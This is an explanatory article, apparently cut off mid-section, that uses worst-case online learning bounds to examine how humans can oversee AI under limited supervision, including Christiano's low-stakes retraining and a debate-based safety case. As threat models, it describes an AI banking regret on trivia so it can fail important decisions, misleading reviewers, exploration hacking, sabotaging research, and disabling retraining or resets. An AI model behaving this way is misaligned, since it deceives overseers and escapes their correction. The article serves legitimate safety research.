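# Worst-case guarantees from online learning and the oversight of AI under limited supervision

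## Mistake bounds, regret and competitive ratios

Online learning is the part of machine-learning theory that studies algorithms which predict one item at a time, find out how each prediction turned out, and adjust before the next. The theory of online algorithms, a neighbouring field of computer science, studies decisions, such as whether to rent or buy, that an algorithm must make before it has seen the rest of its input. Researchers in both fields prove bounds that hold for every possible sequence of inputs, including one that an opponent has picked to do as much damage as possible. Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi (2006), in *Prediction, Learning, and Games*, trace this approach to statisticians of the 1950s, though most of the machine-learning results date from the late 1980s onwards.

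Such bounds are useful to anyone who must supervise an AI system with little human attention. Suppose a system approves or refuses ten thousand requests a week, and its overseers have time to check a hundred. They do not know what next week's requests will be, and these may look unlike anything in the training data. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) consider similar cases in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, such as a human doctor who supervises AI doctors and a driver who can take over from a robotic vehicle. They argue that a sufficiently general agent will inevitably meet novel situations once deployed. The usual statistical guarantees for machine-learning models are weakest in those situations, because they assume that future inputs come from the same distribution as past ones.

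### The game of learner and adversary

In *Online Learning and Online Convex Optimization*, Shalev-Shwartz (2012) describes online learning as a game played in rounds. In each round the learner (the algorithm or AI system) receives an input, gives an answer, sees the correct answer and suffers a loss. For yes/no questions the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. The number of rounds, T, is called the horizon. An imagined adversary picks the inputs. An oblivious adversary fixes them all in advance, while an adaptive adversary reacts to the learner's past actions, much as spammers rewrite their messages to get past a filter.

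The adversary is a device for proving statements of the form "for every sequence of inputs, the learner makes at most so many mistakes", and it need not correspond to a real opponent. The bound therefore covers any sequence that deployment produces, whether the new inputs resemble the training data, drift slowly away from them or change overnight. It requires no assumption about where the data come from, whereas a statistical guarantee depends on such an assumption and no longer applies when it fails.

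Worst-case guarantees in online learning still depend on assumptions. An unrestricted adversary can make the learner wrong in every round by repeating the same question, waiting for the learner's answer and declaring the opposite correct. Every theorem in the field therefore has to restrict something, and judging a theorem largely means identifying that restriction. The standard setting also assumes that the learner is told the correct answer after every round, which overseers who can check only one request in a hundred cannot do. Label-efficient learning is the branch of the field that relaxes this assumption.

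### The halving algorithm

The simplest restriction is on the correct answers. The learner starts with a hypothesis class, which is a set of candidate rules, and the problem is realizable if some rule in the class always gives the correct answer. Suppose the overseers have written 1,024 candidate rules for deciding which requests are acceptable, and one of them is right, but nobody knows which.

An obvious approach is to follow any rule that the answers so far have not contradicted. Each mistake then eliminates at least the rule in use, and in a bad case it eliminates only that one, so the learner can make 1,023 mistakes before it reaches the right rule. The halving algorithm does much better. Littlestone (1988), in *Learning Quickly When Irrelevant Attributes Abound*, took the idea from earlier work and gave it in this form:

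1. Keep a list of all the rules that agree with every correct answer so far. At the start this is the whole class.
2. When a request arrives, apply every rule on the list to it and give the answer that the majority of them give. In a tie, either answer will do.
3. On seeing the correct answer, strike off every rule that disagrees with it.

If the learner makes a mistake, the majority was wrong, so the learner removes at least half the rules from the list. At most 512 rules remain after one mistake, 256 after two, and one after ten. The learner never removes the right rule, so the one left after ten mistakes must be right, and the learner cannot make an eleventh. With N rules, the learner makes at most log₂ N mistakes. This bound does not depend on the number of requests, so the limit here is ten whether there are a thousand requests or a billion.

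Littlestone noted that the argument also works if the learner updates its list only after mistakes. The learner then needs no correction in the rounds it gets right, although somebody still has to notice the ones it gets wrong. More importantly for oversight, he cautioned that the theorem puts no limit on how late the mistakes come, because the adversary controls the order of the inputs. The adversary can repeat one harmless request for as long as it likes before presenting one on which the surviving rules disagree. A learner that has made no mistakes in a million requests may therefore still make all ten.

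The method also has a practical limit, because the learner has to evaluate every surviving rule on every request. This is easy for 1,024 rules but infeasible for a class as large as the possible settings of a neural network's weights, and in that case the bound describes only what is possible in principle.

### Littlestone dimension

The number of rules is a crude measure of how hard a class is to learn. Suppose there are 1,024 types of request and exactly one of them is unacceptable, so that each rule in the class refuses a single type. Littlestone used a class of this shape to show that log₂ N can be far too pessimistic. The halving algorithm makes at most one mistake on it, since a wrong approval identifies the unacceptable type at once. (An overseer may take little comfort from that. The one mistake can be the approval of the one request that should never have gone through, and a mistake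 bound counts it like any other.)

The exact measure is the class's Littlestone dimension, which is defined using complete binary trees that represent the adversary's choices. Each branching point has an input and two branches below it, one for each possible correct answer. The class shatters a tree if, for every path from top to bottom, some rule in the class agrees with all the answers along that path. The Littlestone dimension is the depth of the deepest tree the class shatters.

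An adversary with such a tree of depth d can force d mistakes. It presents the input at the top, declares the learner's answer wrong, follows the branch for the opposite answer, and repeats this with the next input. When it reaches the bottom, some rule in the class still fits everything it has declared, so the sequence is realizable.

In the realizable case, no deterministic learner can guarantee fewer mistakes than the Littlestone dimension, and Littlestone's standard optimal algorithm achieves this bound. It works like halving, but splits the surviving rules by their yes or no answer and predicts the answer of the group with the higher Littlestone dimension, rather than the larger group. Each mistake then lowers the dimension of the surviving list by at least one. If a mistake left the dimension at d, both groups would have dimension d, and joining their two trees of depth d beneath the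 current input would make a tree of depth d + 1 that the list shatters, which contradicts the definition of d. For randomised learners, *Optimal Prediction Using Expert Advice and Randomized Littlestone Dimension* (2023) defines a probabilistic version of the dimension that gives the best possible bound on the expected number of mistakes.

A class of N rules has Littlestone dimension at most log₂ N. The class of 1,024 rules that each mark a different one of 1,024 request types as unacceptable has dimension 1. With ten request types and one rule for every combination of acceptable and unacceptable types, there are also 1,024 rules, but the dimension is 10 and the halving bound is exact.

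### Why thresholds defeat the learner

Some infinite classes have a finite Littlestone dimension. One of the plainest classes imaginable does not. Let each request carry a risk score between 0 and 1, and let each rule refuse everything above some cut-off. Sutherland and Hu (2025), in *Online Learning*, show by binary search that an adversary can make the learner err on this class in every round, for ever:

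- The adversary presents the score 0.5. If the learner approves, the adversary declares that refusal was correct, so the cut-off must lie below 0.5.
- It then presents 0.25, the middle of the range still open. If the learner refuses this time, the adversary declares that approval was correct, and the cut-off lies between 0.25 and 0.5.
- The next score is 0.375, and so on. Each answer halves the range, but the range never becomes empty, so some cut-off always fits everything the adversary has declared.

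When inputs are drawn independently from one fixed distribution, the relevant measure is the VC dimension, the size of the largest set of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. Cut-offs have a VC dimension of 1. A cut-off can approve or refuse any single score, but no pair of scores can receive all four labellings, because a cut-off that refuses the lower score (say 0.3) also refuses the higher one (say 0.6). Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues (2026) note in *Tight Mistake—Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections* that a finite VC dimension is enough for learning from such inputs, whereas a finite mistake bound against an adversary needs a finite Littlestone dimension.

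If the scores are independent random draws and the learner always uses a cut-off that fits the answers so far, its expected number of mistakes over 10,000 rounds is fewer than 20, whereas the adversary can force 10,000. After n scores, the learner can err only if the next one falls between the highest score known to be acceptable and the lowest known to be unacceptable. The new score is then the closest to the true cut-off on its side, which has probability at most 2/(n + 1). Adding these probabilities over all 10,000 rounds gives a total below 20.

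The attack looks contrived because it relies on very fine differences between scores. After twenty rounds the adversary is working inside a range less than a millionth wide, and if the scores allowed only 1,024 different cut-offs, the binary search would end after ten mistakes. But the same problem affects linear classifiers, which separate acceptable from unacceptable inputs by a line or plane. Shalev-Shwartz uses essentially the same construction to show that their Littlestone dimension is also infinite in two or more dimensions. The VC dimension of a class never exceeds its Littlestone dimension, and the cut-offs show that the difference can be arbitrarily large.

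### Regret and the Hedge algorithm

Realizability is a strong assumption. If overseers write down 1,024 rules, every one of them will probably be wrong sometimes. The guarantees for this case bound regret instead of the number of mistakes. Regret is the learner's total loss minus that of a chosen comparator, here the rule in the class with the lowest total loss over the whole sequence. Regret is sublinear if its average per round goes to zero as the horizon grows.

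A deterministic learner cannot guarantee sublinear regret even against just two rules, a result Shalev-Shwartz attributes to Thomas Cover. Suppose one rule always approves and the other always refuses. The adversary can predict the learner's answer in every round and declare the opposite correct, so the learner makes T mistakes in T rounds. One of the two rules agrees with the declared answers at least half the time, so it makes at most T/2 mistakes. The regret is therefore at least T/2, which grows linearly with T.

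The way out is to let the learner flip coins and to make the adversary settle the correct answer before it sees the current flip. The adversary may still know the learner's method and all earlier flips. Under this condition there is a simple algorithm with sublinear expected regret, which Freund and Schapire called Hedge:

1. Give each of the N rules the same weight.
2. In each round, draw a rule at random with probability proportional to its weight, and follow it.
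3. On seeing the correct answer, multiply the weight of every rule by e^(−η × loss), where η is a learning rate chosen beforehand. Rules that were right keep their weight and rules that were wrong lose a little.

With η = √(8 ln N / T), the expected regret is at most √((T/2) ln N). *Modifying Squint for Prediction with Expert Advice in a Changing Environment* (2022) states the bound in this form. For T = 10,000 and N = 1,024, the learning rate is about 0.074, so a wrong answer reduces a rule's weight by about 7%, and the bound is about 186. If the best rule makes 300 mistakes, Hedge makes at most 486 in expectation. With a hundred times as many rounds, the bound grows only tenfold, to about 1,860, and the bound per round falls from 0.019 to 0.0019. Squaring the number of rules, to just over a million, raises the bound for T = 10,000 from 186 to 263.

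Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi prove the bound by following the total weight of all the rules, which starts at N if each rule begins with weight 1. The total can never fall below the weight of the best rule, which is e^(−ηL*) if that rule's total loss is L*. On the other side, an inequality due to Hoeffding shows that in each round the total shrinks at least by the factor e^(−η × expected loss + η²/8). When the learner does badly the total weight therefore drops fast, but it cannot drop below the weight of the best rule, and this ties the two losses together. Taking logarithms gives

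expected regret ≤ (ln N)/η + ηT/8.

The first term is large when η is small, because the learner is slow to abandon bad rules, and the second is large when η is large, because the learner overreacts to single rounds. The stated choice of η makes the two terms equal, at about 93 each in the example. The textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) proves a looser bound of √(2T ln N) in its main text, which would be 372 here, and leaves the sharper analysis to an exercise.

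Choosing η requires knowing T, but overseers rarely know in advance how long a system will stay in service. They can instead shrink η as the rounds go by, which roughly doubles the bound, again to about 373. The bound can be smaller if the best rule makes few mistakes. If the overseers know beforehand that it will make only L* = 50, Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi's refined bound, √(2L* ln N) + ln N, limits regret to about 33 however long the sequence runs.

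A regret bound guarantees few mistakes only if the comparator makes few. If the best of the 1,024 rules is wrong 3,000 times in 10,000, a learner that makes 3,186 mistakes still meets the guarantee. Because only the total matters, sublinear regret also allows a learner to keep making mistakes forever, as long as they become rarer. Plaut and colleagues object that aiming for sublinear regret assumes that no single mistake is catastrophic.

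Letting the learner randomize its predictions does not make cut-off rules learnable in the worst case. Shalev-Shwartz shows that for any class the best achievable regret grows roughly as the square root of the product of the Littlestone dimension and T, so sublinear regret is still impossible when the dimension is infinite, as it is for cut-off rules. A smoothed adversary is weaker because it can choose only a spread-out distribution, from which the input is then drawn at random. In the definition Plaut and colleagues use, no set of inputs may have more than 1/σ times its probability under a uniform draw, for some fixed σ. Against such an adversary, a finite VC dimension is enough for sublinear regret, so cut-off rules become learnable, at rates that depend on σ.

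### Competitive ratio: when to pay for an audit

Mistakes and regret are suitable measures for a learner that answers questions. Overseers also face decisions about money and time in which there is no correct answer to learn. For example, human review of a system might cost 1 unit a day, while a thorough audit that makes further review unnecessary costs 10 units once. Nobody knows how many days the system will stay in use. The audit is a waste if the system is about to be retired, but if it will run for years, any spending on review before the audit is wasted.

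Computer scientists call this the ski rental problem, with skis in place of audits. They judge a strategy by its competitive ratio, which is its cost divided by the lowest cost possible with full knowledge of the future, in the worst case over all possible futures. Someone who knew that the system would run for D days would pay D for reviews if D is below 10 and otherwise buy the audit on the first day, so the lowest possible cost is the smaller of D and 10.

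The best fixed strategy is to review for nine days and buy the audit on the morning of day 10. If the system is retired within nine days, the overseers have spent the optimum. If it runs for ten days or more, they have spent the equivalent of 9 + 10 = 19 days of review when 10 would have been enough, a ratio of 1.9. Any other fixed day is worse, because the adversary can retire the system on the day of the purchase. Buying on day 5 uses 14 against an optimum of 5, a ratio of 2.8, and buying on day 15 uses 24 against 10, a ratio of 2.4. *Controlling Tail Risk in Online Ski-Rental* (2023) gives the best deterministic ratio as 2 − 1/n for an audit equivalent to n days of review.

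Randomising the day of purchase helps here too, provided the system's retirement does not depend on the day drawn. *The Transactional Conflict Problem* (2018) gives the probability of buying the audit on each day. If the audit costs 10 times as much as a day's review, these probabilities rise from about 6% on day 1 to about 15% on day 10, and the expected cost is about 1.54 times the optimum whatever the day of retirement. As the audit becomes more expensive relative to a day's review, the ratio rises towards e/(e − 1), or about 1.58. *Beyond Worst-Case Online Algorithms via Input Subsampling* (Banerjee, Jiang and Munagala, 2026) gives this as the optimal ratio for randomised strategies.

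That figure is an average over the draw, and a single draw can do much worse. In the example there is a 6% chance of buying the audit on the first morning, and if the system is retired that evening, the overseers have paid ten times the optimum. Dinitz, Im and colleagues began the study of strategies that cap the chance of such outcomes, according to *Controlling tail risk in two-slope ski rental* (2025). Information about the future also lowers the ratio. A theorem in *The Transactional Conflict Problem* shows that overseers who know only that the average service life is half the price of the audit, here five days, can achieve a ratio of about 1.35, so a good part of the 1.58 comes from assuming nothing about how long the system will be in service.

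### The three bounds side by side

| Bound | What it counts | Comparator | Main condition | In the examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistake bound (halving) | Wrong answers in total | A rule that is never wrong | Such a rule is in the class | At most 10, for any horizon |
| Regret (Hedge) | Expected wrong answers beyond the comparator's | The best single rule in hindsight | The adversary does not see the current coin flip | At most 186 in 10,000 rounds |
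| Competitive ratio (ski rental) | Cost as a multiple of the comparator's | The best plan with full knowledge of the future | Costs are known and only the duration is not | 1.9, or about 1.54 with randomisation |

Only the mistake bound limits harm in absolute terms, and it requires the strongest condition in the table. Under a regret bound, the average excess loss shrinks toward zero over the rounds, but it is measured against the best single rule applied unchanged from beginning to end. Ski rental uses a more demanding comparator, the best plan for each possible future. In return, the overseers get a guarantee only up to a constant factor that does not shrink with time, so an audit strategy that costs 1.9 times the optimum after ten days still costs 1.9 times the optimum after ten years.

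## Retraining on every decision when no single error matters much

Regret bounds are most useful to overseers who can tolerate a few errors and correct the learner after each one. Paul Christiano, who researches AI alignment (getting AI systems to pursue what their overseers intend), built two proposals on this idea. In *Online guarantees and AI control* he tried to define exactly what it means to assume that an AI system predicts well. In 2021 he defined a class of "low-stakes" situations, in which overseers could rely on continual retraining and would mainly need a good training objective.

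### Online guarantees and the comparison class

Christiano wanted to prove results showing that anyone with an AI that did one task well, such as prediction, could use it to build an AI that did another task well. Such a proof needs a precise assumption about the first AI, and he considered two. Under a batch guarantee, the system trains on many examples and then receives a new one from the same distribution. Its expected performance on the new example is close to that of the best fixed predictor in some comparison class. Under an online guarantee, the system's total performance on every sequence of examples is close to that of the best fixed predictor in the class.

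He preferred the online guarantee because overseers can rarely apply the batch guarantee rigorously to data collected after training. He also thought the online guarantee was almost as easy to achieve, though he conceded that it is a rather crude description of even the algorithms designed to satisfy it.

The comparison class can be much richer than a list of rules. A system that competes with every strategy a living human could carry out does about as well in total as any human. People can learn from a few thousand labelled images and billions of unlabelled ones, so the system must make similar use of the unlabelled images.

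This approach still needs some labels. Christiano was sceptical of plans to train a system on questions whose answers people know and then rely on it for questions nobody can answer. Many models fit the known answers, including one that predicts what people would say even when they are wrong, and no available feedback would distinguish that model from a truthful one.

Regret also depends on the number of rules in the class. After a prediction, the learner can usually work out how every rule would have performed, and regret then grows with the logarithm of the number of rules. If the learner sees only the result of the action it took, it may have to try each rule in turn, and regret can grow in proportion to the number of rules. For the 1,024 candidate rules in the earlier example, that is the difference between roughly 10 and roughly 1,024. A system that refuses requests is often in the second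 situation, because nobody finds out what would have happened had it approved them.

Christiano also distinguished two guarantees for systems that act as well as predict. Suppose a reviewer scores a system's plans. If the guarantee treats the scoring as fixed in advance, the system can meet it by predicting how the reviewer scores plans and submitting the one with the highest predicted score. If the guarantee treats the scoring as something the system's action can affect, the system should also consider how each plan would change the reviewer's judgement, and it may do best with a plan whose covering note misleads the reviewer into scoring generously. Christiano judged the guarantee with fixed payoffs typically easier to obtain and probably more useful for controlling AI. However, it leaves out the effects of actions on later payoffs, which online learning theorists account for with a different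 measure, policy regret.

### A predictor that saves up points

Christiano's own counterexample shows why a guarantee of this kind is not enough. In it, a predictor is guaranteed to do as well as any human in total, and it can predict some trivial detail that looks random to people. Each time it predicts that detail well, it gains a point over the human comparator. It can then give a completely wrong answer whenever somebody relies on it for an important decision, lose a point, and still meet the guarantee.

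For example, a predictor could make 1,100 predictions, each scored from 0 to 1. On 1,000 of them, all about trivial details, the best human strategy averages 0.5 and the predictor averages 0.6. On the other 100, which matter, the human strategy scores 1 every time and the predictor scores 0.

| Strategy | 1,000 trivial predictions | 100 important predictions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best human strategy | 500 | 100 | 600 |
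| The predictor | 600 | 0 | 600 |
| The predictor on trivia, human judgement on the rest | 600 | 100 | 700 |

A thousand gains of 0.1 offset a hundred total failures, so the predictor has zero regret against the best human strategy even though it has ruined every decision that anyone cared about.

Christiano thought this a very unnatural way for a predictor to behave. His fix starts from the last row of the table, where a person who consulted the predictor but used ordinary judgement for the important decisions would score 700. He proposed comparing the system with simple modifications of itself, such as every strategy humans could follow while consulting it, or every linear rule that takes its output as an extra input. The predictor's regret against that class is 100 in 1,100 rounds. If it continues this way, its regret grows linearly, which a sublinear bound rules out.

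He called the repair "an unsatisfying approach, to say the least", and a calculation supports his view. If a bound of the same form as Hedge's held against 1,024 such modifications, regret over 1,100 predictions could still reach about 62, enough to ruin 62 of the 100 important decisions. Over 110,000 predictions, 10,000 of them important, the limit would be about 617, or 6% of the important ones. The repair therefore makes ruined decisions rarer as the run gets longer, but doesn't eliminate them. Overseers who can tell in advance which decisions are important could give those more weight in the score, but this would also loosen the regret bound, which grows in proportion to the largest possible loss in a single round.

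### The low-stakes bound

Christiano's 2021 proposal is for low-stakes situations, where the largest loss from any single decision is small. Overseers in these situations care very little about any small number of decisions and a great deal about average behaviour over periods much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain. This requires that no AI system can corrupt the training process or seize resources faster than retraining can change its behaviour.

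In the formal definition, U[t](y) is the expected utility if the system outputs y at step t and behaves as an aligned system would at every later step. The number ρ is the largest possible difference in U[t] between two outputs, so it measures how much a single decision can matter. The latency k is the delay before feedback takes effect, so the developers can train on everything up to step t before the system has to decide at step t + k. The goal is a total utility within O(ρk√T) of an aligned system's, where O(…) means "at most a constant times" and the constant does not depend on the horizon T.

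The derivation splits the total loss into one term per decision:

1. Write y[t] for the system's actual output and y\*[t] for the output of an aligned system. A system that was aligned throughout would achieve U[1](y\*[1]), and the actual system achieves U[T](y[T]). The shortfall is the difference between them.
2. U[t] assumes aligned behaviour after step t. The expected utility after the actual output at step t is therefore the same as the expected utility of the aligned output at the next step: U[t](y[t]) = U[t+1](y\*[t+1]).
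3. When this is substituted repeatedly, the intermediate terms cancel, and the shortfall equals the sum over all steps of U[t](y\*[t]) − U[t](y[t]).
4. Each term in the sum is at most ρ. The sum is the system's regret against the aligned system in an ordinary online learning game. If the loss is convex (bowl-shaped, so that moving downhill always leads towards the lowest point) and the aligned comparator is fixed, stochastic gradient descent keeps this regret within O(ρ√T). Stochastic gradient descent is the standard way of training neural networks, by small corrections after each example or batch.
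5. Delayed feedback makes the regret larger. Imagine k learners taking turns, so that each has its feedback before its next turn. Each one faces T/k rounds and loses about ρ√(T/k). Together they lose about ρ√(kT), which is no more than ρk√T.

For instance, suppose aligned behaviour would have an expected utility of 100, and a system makes three decisions that reduce it by 2, 0 and 1. Expected utility falls to 98, stays there and then falls to 97, so the total shortfall of 3 is the sum of the three losses. The losses add up this way because each decision's loss is defined to include all its later consequences, assuming nothing else goes wrong afterwards.

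Whether the bound is any use depends on the numbers. The table takes the hidden constant to be 1.

| Largest loss per decision (ρ) | Latency (k) | Decisions (T) | Most that could be lost | ρk√T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | 100 | 10,000 | $1 million | $1 million |
| $100 | 100 | 1 million | $100 million | $10 million |
| $100 | 100 | 100 million | $10 billion | $100 million |
| $1 billion, the whole firm | 1 | 1 million | $1 billion | $1 trillion |

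The bound in the first row guarantees nothing, because even a system that got every decision as wrong as possible would satisfy it. With a hundred times as many decisions, the bound limits the loss to a tenth of the worst case, and with ten thousand times as many, to a hundredth. The bound in the last row also guarantees nothing, because one decision can destroy everything of value and retraining after every step does not prevent that.

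The latency k has a large effect on the guarantee. The bound ρk√T is smaller than the worst case ρT only when T exceeds k². If a system makes 10,000 decisions a week and its developers retrain it weekly, the bound drops below the worst case only after 100 million decisions, or about 190 years. The sharper bound ρ√(kT) limits the loss to a tenth of the worst case after a million decisions, or about two years.

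Overseers can plan for the harm that distribution shift causes. When the inputs change, the system may do badly for a while, but its developers train it on the new inputs and it adapts. If each decision matters little, the errors it makes while adapting do little harm in total. Nobody has to anticipate the new inputs, because the system trains on the decisions that arise.

This assumes that the developers can score those decisions correctly. They cannot compute U[t], since the best decision may depend on facts that become known only years later, so in practice they must judge what is best given present knowledge. In effect, the training signal rather than the model must handle new situations. Christiano also saw a danger in low-stakes settings. Even if safeguards made every large change slow, the world could still deteriorate through thousands of small steps that people did not understand,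 and retraining on a bad objective would reinforce those steps.

### Three objections

Step 4 of the derivation requires convex losses, but neural network losses are not convex. Christiano acknowledged this and argued heuristically that if gradient descent fails to find the best settings, the failure handicaps unaligned models as well as aligned ones, so the fair comparator is the best model that training can find. Anyone proposing a satisfactory alignment method would have to show anyway that an aligned model is not much harder to find than an unaligned one. The experiments he knew of were broadly consistent with an online bound, and he said he would change his mind if new experiments were not.

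The reply is a reasonable guide to research, but nobody has turned it into a theorem. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, wrote in its 2025 alignment agenda that learning theory predicts convergence to a near-optimum "only if everything is convex". Resolution, a nonprofit research organisation launched in 2026, notes that guarantees of convergence to safe behaviour exist for some reinforcement learning algorithms but not for neural networks. It aims for theorems that hold under stated assumptions about training, and does not intend to prove such guarantees for neural networks.

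In an exchange with Christiano, the computer engineer Wei Dai pointed out that a system can meet its regret bound and still fail badly if no model in the comparison class copes with next year's inputs. Christiano agreed that a separate argument was needed to show that some model in the class does well, and he hoped to supply it by breaking hard tasks into subtasks that are "not too hard".

Dai then asked about regret that has not yet occurred. If a system's regret so far is 1,000 below the proven limit, the bound still allows it to get the next 1,000 questions wrong. Christiano accepted this too, but said he wanted only a guarantee about the average, and 1,001 further questions might be a tiny fraction of training. Dai replied that the remaining errors might occur after deployment, when AI systems work far faster than people can give feedback. Christiano granted that this could happen with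 any machine-learning system. He was fairly optimistic that people would eventually need to answer only very simple questions, or none at all, but this was a hope about a training method still in development, and the bound does not shorten the wait for feedback.

The most serious objection is that an error could disable the retraining itself. Christiano described a model that meets unfamiliar inputs and fails by dismantling the mechanism that was supposed to correct it. Even if a system is right 99.99% of the time, a single error that switches off retraining stops all later feedback, so k is no longer finite and the bound no longer holds. The low-stakes definition excludes such events by assumption. Formal results on irreversible errors have to replace that assumption with something else, such as a mentor the system can ask.

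Christiano had already sketched an approach to these cases in a 2016 post, reposted as *Learning with catastrophes* (2019). He defined a catastrophe as an event so bad that overseers will not accept it even once. During training, an oracle (a human, or a team of humans and AI systems) can examine any record of observations and actions, including invented ones, and say whether it is catastrophic. There is no time to consult the oracle during real use. Given unlimited access to it in training, overseers can harden any online learner by searching, before each real episode, through every possible environment for one in which the learner causes a catastrophe, training the learner against that case, and repeating until none is left. The process converges for a competent learner because the number of corrections is at most the time needed to learn the best catastrophe-free policy, plus the number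 of episodes.

The search makes this impractical. Even with only two possible observations at each of 50 steps, there are about 10¹⁵ sequences to try. Christiano suggested replacing the search with an adversary, a second AI trained to find catastrophic cases, but he did not think this would work on its own. The AI researcher Rohin Shah questioned the scheme's assumption that some policy avoids catastrophe whatever the environment does. An environment can always produce a disaster regardless of the agent's actions, so the oracle has to judge whether the agent acted badly given what the agent could have known, rather than judge by outcomes alone. This standard is harder to define and covers fewer disasters.

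### The debate safety case

The most developed use of the low-stakes assumption so far is a safety case, a structured argument that a particular system is safe in a particular setting. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) considers an AI agent that does AI research inside a company. The agent works in an offline datacentre for a fixed period, say 12 hours, replacing one or two weeks of human work. It then sends out something like a research paper, and the developers reset the datacentre.

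The developers train the agent through debate. Two AI systems argue over whether an answer is correct, a model that simulates human judges decides who won, and training rewards the winner. The safety case rests on four claims:

1. Training has taught the system to play the debate game about as well as possible.
2. A system that plays this well gives wrong answers in at most a small fraction ε′ of cases.
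3. During deployment, continued training keeps the error rate below a slightly larger fraction ε.
4. In this setting, a system with error rate ε cannot cause an unacceptable outcome.

Claim 3 is Christiano's retraining argument. Debate evaluates every answer and action during deployment, and the developers retrain the system every k steps. Because the objective is now imperfect, Buhl and colleagues' bound has an extra term: O(ρk√T + ρε′T). With ρ = $100, k = 100 and an error rate ε′ of 1%, the first term is $10 million after a million decisions and the second is $1 million. Both reach $100 million after 100 million decisions, after which the second term dominates. The average loss per decision approaches $1, so the regret is no longer sublinear, and only a better objective would lower that average.

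For claim 4, Buhl and colleagues pessimistically assume that every remaining error is as harmful as an adversary could make it, then ask how many bad actions it would take to sabotage a piece of research. Suppose successful sabotage needs 50 bad actions, and an agent takes 10,000 actions in one run with an error rate of 0.1%. About 10 of those actions are bad, so one run is probably safe. Five runs working towards the same end could reach 50, so the argument depends on the resets and on runs being unable to coordinate. Buhl and colleagues point out that an agent might interfere with the resets, or that copies might coordinate without contact because they are the same underlying system.

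This is considerably stronger than an ordinary average-case guarantee. UK AISI observes that standard learning theory treats the remaining errors as random, whereas a capable system might choose where to make them. Even a system that made no errors could do some harm. *Unexploitable search*, a companion piece to the safety case, considers tasks with many correct answers, such as advising on which experiments to run. A misaligned system could give sound advice every time and still steer the research by consistently leaving certain options out.

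The proposed remedy is a game that forces the system to vary its choices. A second player secretly picks a test for "evil" outputs and wins if the system's output fails the test and the player can produce an output of similar quality that passes. If every bad output has a good alternative of similar quality, then with unlimited computation at least half of the system's outputs at equilibrium are good. One commenter objected that the game might push a well-behaved system towards bad outputs half the time, and saw no way to reduce the share of bad outputs from one half to nearly zero. The reply was that for low-stakes work it might be enough to stop the system from pursuing the same hidden aim across many tasks.

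Claims 1 and 2 also have gaps. Buhl and colleagues do not know how to rule out exploration hacking, in which a model avoids trying certain successful strategies so that training will not reinforce them. Debate also suffers from obfuscated arguments, which contain a flaw that neither debater can feasibly find. To deal with these, *An alignment safety case sketch* relied on a new form of debate that *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) set out a month later. One debater breaks a claim into parts and the other assigns each part a probability, without having to locate the flaw. The method requires that slight changes in those probabilities not change the overall answer much. Geoffrey Irving, who co-authored the safety case and later co-founded Resolution, told 80,000 Hours in 2026 that there was still no good solution to obfuscated arguments. He also said that no one could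 yet prove that methods of this family work at scale, even in a toy setting.

Buhl and colleagues conclude that the argument is not strong with current techniques, and that claims 3 and 4 fail in a high-stakes setting. They suggest training on candidate actions before the system carries any out, which would help with claim 3 but only partly with claim 4. UK AISI's agenda mentions averaging over many outputs so that nobody acts on any single output alone.

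It is also doubtful that automated research is low-stakes. Buhl and colleagues hope that early systems under careful conditions could do alignment research that makes later, more dangerous systems safe. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that such research could produce catastrophically misleading safety cases even if no AI is trying to sabotage it, because its errors are likely to be harder to spot than those in human work. In most fields, later attempts correct errors that nobody noticed at first, but a company that releases a dangerous system because of a mistaken safety case may not get another attempt. The agent in its sealed datacentre may be unable to do much damage directly, but ρ also has to include any damage that results when people act on its papers.

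The assumption is also harder to satisfy at scale. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) argues that making individual failures rare does not solve the problem in practice, because rare, extreme failures dominate when systems run at scale. At one failure in a million, a system that makes a billion decisions fails about a thousand times. If ρ is $100, those failures cost at most about $100,000 in total, but the same failure rate is far too high if even one of them can disable the retraining.

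## Choosing which outputs a human checks

Retraining corrects a system after it has made an error, whereas a human check can stop a harmful output before release if someone has time to check it. Suppose again that a system produces 10,000 outputs a week and its overseers can check 100. A monitoring model gives each output a risk score, an estimate of the probability that it is harmful. The system releases every output that nobody checks.

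If all the outputs could wait until Friday, the overseers would sort them by score and check the top 100. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) notes that only the order of the scores matters here, so a monitor that overstated every risk tenfold would do no damage. But many outputs cannot wait, because a customer expects a reply or an agent needs permission for its next step. The overseers then have to check or release each output before they see the next one, and a check used on a 5% risk on Monday is no longer available for a 50% risk on Thursday.

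Existing models of human review mostly assume that work arrives at random. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) studies a language model that can pass its answers to a queue of human experts. The best policy sends an answer to the experts if the language model's accuracy at that confidence level falls below a threshold, which depends on the time left and the queue's length. *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024) analyses a similar problem at social media companies, and cites Facebook's figures of about 15,000 reviewers for 60 billion posts a month. Results that hold for every order of arrival come mainly from research on advertising budgets. The researchers did not apply these results to AI oversight, so applying them to human checks is only an illustration.

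### A bar that rises as the checks run out

In the online knapsack problem, items arrive one at a time, each with a weight and a value, and an algorithm must immediately accept or reject each one without exceeding a fixed capacity. Here the capacity is 100 checks, and each check uses one unit. The value of a check is the output's risk, so the total value is the expected number of harmful outputs that reviewers stop, provided they recognise the harmful outputs they check. Because the aim is now to maximise a total rather than minimise one, the competitive ratio is the best plan's value divided by the rule's value.

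Without a limit on how far values can differ, no deterministic rule has a finite ratio. Chakrabarty, Zhou and Lukose (2007), in *Budget Constrained Bidding in Keyword Auctions and Online Knapsack Problems*, show this with two short sequences. Suppose the overseers have one check and the first output carries an expected harm of 1. If the rule releases it, the adversary sends only a harmless output afterwards, and the rule has prevented no harm when it could have prevented 1. If the rule checks it, the adversary next sends an output with an expected harm of a million, or any larger number, and the overseers have no check left.

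Chakrabarty and colleagues therefore make two assumptions. Each item is small relative to the capacity, and its value per unit of capacity lies between a known minimum L and a known maximum U. Let z be the fraction of the checks that the overseers have already spent. The rule checks an output if its risk is at least

Ψ(z) = (L/e) × (Ue/L)^z,

and releases it otherwise. Its competitive ratio is ln(U/L) + 1.

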